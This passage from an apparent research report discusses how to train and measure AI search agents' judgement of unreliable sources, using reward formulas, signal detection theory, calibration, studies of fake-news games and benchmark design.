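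### Combining citations with correct answers

Zhang and colleagues keep the correct answer as the main goal and add a smaller reward for evidence. Their method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), breaks a question into separate facts. A fact counts if the answer names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and a chain of other supported facts connects it to the final answer. The reward is

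reward = 0.7 × C + 0.3 × C × F

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer scores zero however well it cites its sources. F is the share of facts that count, divided by the highest share in the same group of attempts. If the best attempt establishes eight of ten facts, a correct answer that establishes four scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

On BrowseComp, a difficult test of web search, the larger of two agents got 24.8% of the questions right with this reward and 18.9% when training rewarded only correct answers. When the researchers stopped requiring facts to connect to the final answer, the smaller agent's accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%, because it learned to collect well-supported facts about the wrong things. When they also rewarded wrong answers for their evidence, accuracy fell to 13.3%.

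CaRR checks whether a page supports a fact, but not whether the page is reliable or whether two pages draw on the same original source, so a junk site that states the right fact counts as much as an official record. The six-question check covers independence and disagreement, but not whether the answer is right. It would make sense to combine them by giving the grounding reward only to correct answers, with an exception for official sources that don't need a second page.

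### Rewarding probabilities and decisions

An agent reading rumors often can't give a definite answer, so training should also reward it for stating the right probability. A scoring rule is *proper* if an agent gets the best average score by reporting the probability that its evidence supports. One example is the squared error. If the agent reports a probability q, its penalty is (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. When the evidence supports a probability p, the average penalty is

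p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The agent can't change the last term, but it can make the first one zero by reporting q = p. Both exaggeration and excessive doubt therefore worsen its score.

Suppose three agents read the gossip site's story about the mayor, which has about a 14% chance of being true, along with four copies of it. One agent dismisses the site completely, a second counts the story once, and a third counts the copies as independent reports. The table compares three ways of scoring the agents. When answers are scored as right or wrong, an agent answers "true" if its probability is above 50%. The last column scores the agents on the print shop's decisions about whether to reserve a worker for $100 and whether to buy $9,000 worth of poster board.

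| Agent | Reported probability | Answers that are right | Average squared error | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses the site | 0% | 86% | 0.136 | $0 |
| Counts the story once | 14% | 86% | 0.118 | $186 |
| Counts five reports | 93% | 14% | 0.744 | −$7,450 |

A reward for right answers can't distinguish the agent that weighs the story correctly from the one that ignores it, since both answer "false" every time. Squared error distinguishes them slightly, and profit does so more clearly, because only the agent that weighs the story correctly reserves the worker.

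A reward based on decisions also has a weakness, because it can miss errors in the reported probability. An agent that reported 60% would make the same two decisions as one that reported 14%, and would earn the same profit. To correct such errors, training needs decisions with many different action thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the penalty is the threshold when the agent wrongly acts and one minus the threshold when it wrongly holds back. The average penalty is then exactly half the squared error, so the two kinds of reward teach the agent the same thing. A developer who cares most about a few serious decisions can instead use more thresholds close to the ones for those decisions.

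Both rewards need well-chosen training claims. If half the claims are true, an agent will learn that a report with a likelihood ratio of 3 makes a claim 75% likely, which is far too high for a claim that had a 5% chance of being true before the report. The model also must not be able to judge the claims from memory, so they should be about things such as invented facts or events after pretraining.

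### Deciding by Bayes' rule whether to take advice

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put a wrapper around it, meaning software that calls the model several times and combines the results by a fixed rule. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, built one for agents that receive advice during a task. They designed it mainly for advisors who might lie, but its decision rule can apply to careless ones too. At each step, separate calls to the model do three things:

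1. Read the advice and identify the action it recommends.
2. Rate that action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal) without seeing the advice.
3. Choose an action without seeing the advice.

The wrapper keeps an estimate, λ, of how useful the advisor is. If the rating is v, Bayes' rule gives

revised estimate = λ(1 + v) / (λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v))

The wrapper then closes a fraction, 0.5 × |v|, of the gap between λ and this revised estimate by moving λ. When the advisor's action differs from the agent's own choice, the wrapper follows the advice only if λ is higher than the agent's estimated success rate acting alone.

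Suppose λ starts at 0.5, the agent succeeds 70% of the time on its own, and it rates each of the advisor's good suggestions 0.6. λ rises to 0.59, then 0.67, then 0.73, so the wrapper ignores the first two suggestions and accepts the third. In a task with only one decision, the wrapper would accept the advice only if the agent rated it about 0.9 or higher. The models in the study gave good advice an average rating of 0.54.

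This caution made good advice less helpful. Without the wrapper, good advice raised the success rate of six models by an average of 19.9 points, to 91.1%. Adding the wrapper lowered their success rate with good advice by 17.2 points. Robinson and colleagues say the wrapper largely kept the benefits of good advice, but these averages suggest that it lost most of them. The study had only 24 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

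For careless sources, λ could start at the source's track record instead of 0.5. A travel forum that is right 80% of the time would start above the agent's own 70%, and the wrapper would follow its advice unless the model rated the action as clearly bad. A harder problem is that the model rates the action without seeing the advice. If a forum user warns that the 9:15 bus no longer runs and suggests the 8:45, a model that has only the old timetable will rate leaving early as unnecessary. The wrapper would work better if it separated the factual claims in the advice from the recommendation, checked them, and gave the model the ones it confirmed.

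### Developers' written guidance

Anthropic and OpenAI also address sources in the documents they publish on how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to use judgment about material such as search results and tool outputs. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, but should be skeptical of low-quality websites. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, instructions inside web pages, files and tool outputs have no authority by default, and Anthropic has a similar rule.

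Rules about instructions can keep a model from obeying a page without keeping it from believing the page. The gossip site's story about the mayor contains no instructions, so a model could follow these rules perfectly and still be 90% sure that she has resigned. Anthropic's advice about low-quality websites applies to the story, but it doesn't specify how skeptical to be, and a model could satisfy it by ignoring such sites altogether. Worked examples, such as one about a copied gossip story, would make the advice more precise.

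## Measuring whether an agent weighs sources well

A developer who trains a model to be skeptical of weak websites needs to know whether it now judges them better. A useful test includes both false and true claims, with some of the true ones coming from weak sources. The simplest measure, the share of false claims the model rejects, rewards blanket suspicion because an agent that believes nothing would get a perfect score.

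### Separating skill from suspicion

Suppose an agent accepts 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. After a warning about unreliable websites, it accepts 60% of true claims and 25% of false ones. It now rejects 75% of false claims, up from 40%, which looks like a big improvement. Even the gap between the two acceptance rates has grown, from 30 points to 35.

Signal detection theory, which came out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, separates the ability to tell true from false from a general readiness to say "true". It treats each claim as giving the agent a stronger or weaker impression of truth, and the agent accepts the claim if the impression passes a cutoff. True claims make stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is called d′. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width,

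d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.282. Before the warning, d′ was 1.282 − 0.253, or about 1.03. After it, d′ was 0.253 + 0.674, or about 0.93. The warning raised the agent's cutoff but did not improve its discrimination. If the agent had kept its original d′ and only raised its cutoff until it accepted 25% of false claims, it would have accepted 64% of true ones.

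The small drop in d′ could be due to chance. With 200 true and 200 false claims before the warning, and the same number of new ones after it, the margin of error for the change would be about 0.4. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 3,100 true and 3,100 false claims both before and after the warning.

The formula can also mislead if the two bell curves have different widths. When an agent gives probabilities or ratings, a researcher can avoid assuming equal widths by trying every possible cutoff and plotting the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted. The area under this curve is the chance that the agent rates a random true claim above a random false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

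Some decisions, such as buying the poster board, call for stronger evidence than others, so a higher cutoff is not always a mistake. Measuring the cutoff separately is still useful, because a developer can change it without making the agent any better at reading sources.

### Games that teach people to spot fake news

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about training people to spot fake news. In Bad News, an online game played more than a million times, the player is a fake-news creator who gains followers through tactics such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. Its designers hoped that seeing these tricks in a weak form would "inoculate" players against them. Early studies found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game.

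*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzes five papers on two similar games, Go Viral! and Bad News. Some of the original researchers had collected ratings of true headlines but left them out of their main analysis or never reported them. Compared with people who played Tetris or nothing, players improved their discrimination by 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Their tendency to call headlines false rose by 0.41. The margin of error for discrimination runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, so the reanalysis does not show that the games are useless.

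The choice of headlines can also create a false improvement. In the largest study, with 13,564 players, the area under the curve rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but the two true headlines were about well-known events and the researchers had made up the three false ones. In a Go Viral! experiment, discrimination improved a week later even among people who had played Tetris instead, probably because the last set of headlines was easier.

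A study in India found a larger benefit from the Bad News game, but all 1,002 participants saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. The area under the curve, which measures how well participants told true headlines from false ones, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and suspicion did not change significantly either. Each test had only two true headlines, so the study could have missed a small benefit. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications that used more true posts. In these, the game reduced belief in true posts as much as in false ones, or almost as much.

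Other kinds of advice can have the same side effect. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed social media posts to 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The posts contained fact-checks, tips for judging news or coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated three true statements and two false ones. In the United States, five of the six kinds of post reduced belief in the false statements, and four reduced belief in the true ones. A fact-check that named the politician responsible lowered ratings of false statements by 0.35 points on a four-point scale and ratings of true ones by 0.11 points.

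Only the fact-checks widened the gap between ratings of true and false statements, and only in the United States. None of the posts had a significant effect in Hong Kong, and the American effects had disappeared a week later. The gap is also an imperfect measure because it can grow without any improvement in telling true statements from false ones, as it did for the warned agent.

Supporters of inoculation have since replied with a much larger analysis. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this result fairly decisive but points out that all the data came from the research group's own studies.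 The large sample makes chance an unlikely explanation, but all 33 experiments could share a flaw, such as fake headlines with unrealistically obvious warning signs. Inoculation probably helps people with headlines like those in the experiments, but its value for ordinary careless reporting is much less certain.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that practice with feedback may work better than lists of warning signs. When another team added feedback exercises to Bad News, discrimination improved by only 0.06 standard deviations.

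### When raising trust gains more

Extra suspicion is especially harmful when most of what people read is true. In *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information*, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) estimate that people in experiments accept about 60% of true news and 30% of fake news. Their simulations score a group by the share of reliable news it accepts minus the share of misinformation it accepts, according to Digital Content Next. Their main result, quoted by Nieman Lab (2022), is that accepting even 1% more reliable news can raise the score more than ending all belief in misinformation.

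Suppose both shares are measured out of everything the group reads, 3% of which is false, and the group believes 30% of the false stories. Ending that belief would raise the score by 0.9 points (3% × 30%), while accepting one more of every hundred true stories would raise it by 0.97 points (97% × 1%).

This argument is much weaker for low-quality sources. If half the stories on a gossip site are false, ending belief in them would raise the score by 15 points. Readers would have to accept 90% of the true stories, up from 60%, to gain as much. The warning in the first example would raise the score only if more than about 46% of the claims were false. The score also weights a harmless rumor the same as a dangerous one, so it can't show whether an agent is more cautious about the dangerous ones.

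### How far an estimate should move

An agent can also partly believe a source. Weight of advice is the share of the distance that an estimate moves toward the source's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (source's estimate − initial estimate)

Pradhan and Goley adapted this measure for their group chats. They compared the weight models gave to valid statistics with the weight models gave to impossible ones, so they did not need to know exactly how much weight the analyst deserved.

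If the source's likelihood ratio is known, Bayes' rule gives the right weight. When a source says that a claim is true, its estimate is 100%. For an agent that starts at probability p and reads a report with likelihood ratio R,

right weight = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

The right weight for a source depends on how probable the claim was beforehand. At a starting probability of 5%, the gossip site's ratio of 3 justifies a weight of 9%, which moves the agent to 14%, and the careful newspaper's ratio of 60 justifies a weight of 75%. At a starting probability of 50%, the right weights would be 50% for the gossip site and 97% for the newspaper. An agent that always gave the gossip site a weight of 50% would be correct in the second case, but in the first it would raise the probability that the mayor resigned from 5% to about 53%.

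For a number, such as the size of a crowd, the right weight depends on how large each side's errors usually are. If the errors are independent and have no consistent direction,

right weight = (agent's typical error)² / ((agent's typical error)² + (source's typical error)²)

Suppose an agent estimates a crowd at 10,000 and is typically off by 3,000, while a blogger estimates it at 16,000 and is typically off by 6,000. The agent should give the blogger's estimate a weight of 20% and revise its own to 11,200.

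An agent's average weight across sources can be correct even when it makes serious mistakes on individual sources. If half the sources deserve a weight of 10% and the other half deserve 70%, an agent that gives every source 40% has the right average but treats good and bad sources alike. Researchers should therefore compare the agent's weight with the correct weight for each source.

### Calibration

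An agent is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. For example, 70% of the claims it considers 70% likely should be true. Suppose an agent judges 200 claims as follows.

| Agent's probability | Claims | Number true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 50% | 60 | 21 | 35% |
| 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The agent is about right when doubtful but far too confident when nearly sure. Its average squared error is 0.194, which would fall to 0.169 if it replaced its three probabilities with the shares in the last column.

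Calibration alone isn't enough. Since 57 of the 200 claims are true, an agent that gave every claim a probability of 28.5% would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination. Its squared error would be 0.204, the highest of the three.

An agent can also look calibrated because its errors about different sources cancel out. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to each of 100 stories from a newspaper, of which 90 are true, and each of 100 stories from a gossip site, of which 50 are true. Overall, 70% of the stories are true, but the agent trusts the newspaper too little and the gossip site too much. A test should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of source.

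### The DeepStress score

Rousseau and colleagues wanted a score that would give search agents some credit for declining to answer from bad documents. Each answer in DeepStress earns

- 1 if it is correct
- 0 if it is wrong or lacks a properly marked ending
- 1 − ρ if the agent declines or runs out of searches

The reliability of the evidence, ρ, is the share of documents that look trustworthy times the share that are relevant times the share that are factually correct. If half the documents are false but all of them look trustworthy and are relevant, ρ is 0.5 and declining earns 0.5.

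Under this score, an agent should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above 1 − ρ. It can never gain by answering when the documents are worthless, but when they are perfect it should always guess, even if it is only 1% sure, because declining earns nothing. Outside the test, the right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

The next table compares three imaginary agents, which never read a document, with two of the systems that Rousseau and colleagues tested. Two of the imaginary agents know a third of the answers from memory, which is about the share that GPT-5-mini answered correctly without documents at medium reasoning effort. The last column averages the seven test conditions. In three of them, no documents were good on the property being varied, in another three, half were, and in the last, all the documents were good.

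| Agent | None good | Half good | All good | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Answers from memory, otherwise guesses wrong | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Answers from memory, otherwise declines | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Search-R1 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5-mini (high) | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

On average, an agent that always declines would outscore all six of the systems that were not GPT models. Rousseau and colleagues give the formula for such an agent's score and report each type of outcome separately. They also advise against using HotpotQA, the easier set of questions, without measuring how many a model can answer from memory. Both precautions are necessary because the score alone can't show whether an agent read its sources well.

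Another problem is that an agent earns full credit for declining when every document looks untrustworthy, even though the documents are supposed to be accurate. Rousseau and colleagues argue that nobody should require an agent to rely on a source that looks unreliable. That is reasonable for a medical question, but the score then can't detect an agent that discards good information because its source looks unreliable.

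### A test based on decisions

A better test would use invented towns, people and events, so that an agent could not answer from memory. A program would decide which claims are true and then produce reports from sources with fixed error rates. The agent would see those rates, or enough past claims whose truth is known to estimate them. Since the researcher would know how the program made each report, they could calculate how probable each claim is given the reports.

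Most cases would come in matched pairs that differ in one respect. That difference should change the agent's belief in some pairs but not in others.

| Change within the pair | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The source has a worse track record | Belief falls by a known amount |
| The same report has a clickbait style, which this source uses equally for true and false stories | No change |
| A second source reports the claim independently | Belief rises |
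| A second site copies the first, in the same or different words | No change |
| An impossible statistic replaces a valid one | Belief falls |
| The source gains from being believed | Belief falls, unless the claim goes against its interest |

Each agent should see the two versions in separate sessions, with half the runs starting from each version. The weak sources must also report many true claims that appear nowhere else, so that an agent does worse if it ignores those sources.

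The agent would then give a probability and make a decision with stated payoffs. The score would be its regret, which is the average payoff of the best policy that uses only the evidence the agent had, minus the average payoff of the agent's own choices. If a story is 14% likely to be true and acting on it would win or lose the same amount, declining is correct even if the story turns out to be true.

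Suppose every claim has a 5% chance of being true before any report, and the agent is equally likely to see a report from one gossip site, that report and two copies of it, reports from three independent gossip sites, or a report from the careful newspaper. The correct probabilities after these reports are 14%, 14%, 59% and 76%. In each situation the agent faces three decisions. Acting on a true claim gains $90, $50 or $10, and acting on a false one loses $10, $50 or $90, so the agent should act only if the probability is above 10%, 50% or 90%, respectively. In the table, a false claim counts as rejected if the agent gives it a probability below 50%.

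| Agent | False claims rejected | Average regret per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs everything correctly | 73% | $0 |
| Counts copies as independent reports | 36% | $3.03 |
| Ignores gossip sites | 90% | $5.39 |
| Believes nothing | 100% | $13.05 |
| Believes everything | 0% | $22.57 |

The agent that believes nothing rejects every false claim but misses every profitable action. The agent that ignores gossip sites also rejects more false claims than the best policy does, but it misses low-stakes actions that were worth taking on weak evidence.

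The ranking depends on the payoffs. If the only decision were the one with a 50% threshold, counting copies would cost $9.09 on average and ignoring gossip sites would cost $2.17. Developers should choose payoffs that resemble the decisions their agent will face. They could also let the agent pay for another check before deciding, to see whether it checks too much or too little.

The test also needs some real claims that were settled after the model's training ended, because sources about invented towns are tidier than those on the web. Nobody would know the correct probabilities for the real claims, but researchers could still measure calibration, squared error and profit. Live searching need not make the test very expensive, since about ten searches per question in DeepStress were probably enough to rank systems by DeepStress's own score, though not by the share of correct answers.

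### What existing tests cover

Researchers have built many of these parts separately. Schuster and colleagues used invented facts, matched pairs and repeated reports, but neither of their conflicting tables was true, so they could measure what models preferred but not whether the models were right. Ahdritz and Kleiman also invented their facts, but their test gives no credit for using a weak source. Pradhan and Goley's matched messages come closest to the pairs described above. DeepStress lets the agent run its own searches and includes accurate documents that look untrustworthy.

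*MERRIN* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the live web with 162 questions that require images, video or other non-text evidence. The best agent answered 40.1% correctly. Only 1.8% of the sources agents selected were the right ones, compared with 38.1% for people. But giving the best agent the right evidence raised its accuracy only to 47.7%, so a low score on this test mostly reflects trouble interpreting evidence and is a poor measure of trust in weak sources.

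These five tests score preferences, estimates or answers. Robinson and colleagues score actions, but only by success rate, which treats all failures alike. Adding payoffs to tasks like theirs would be a practical way to start measuring regret.
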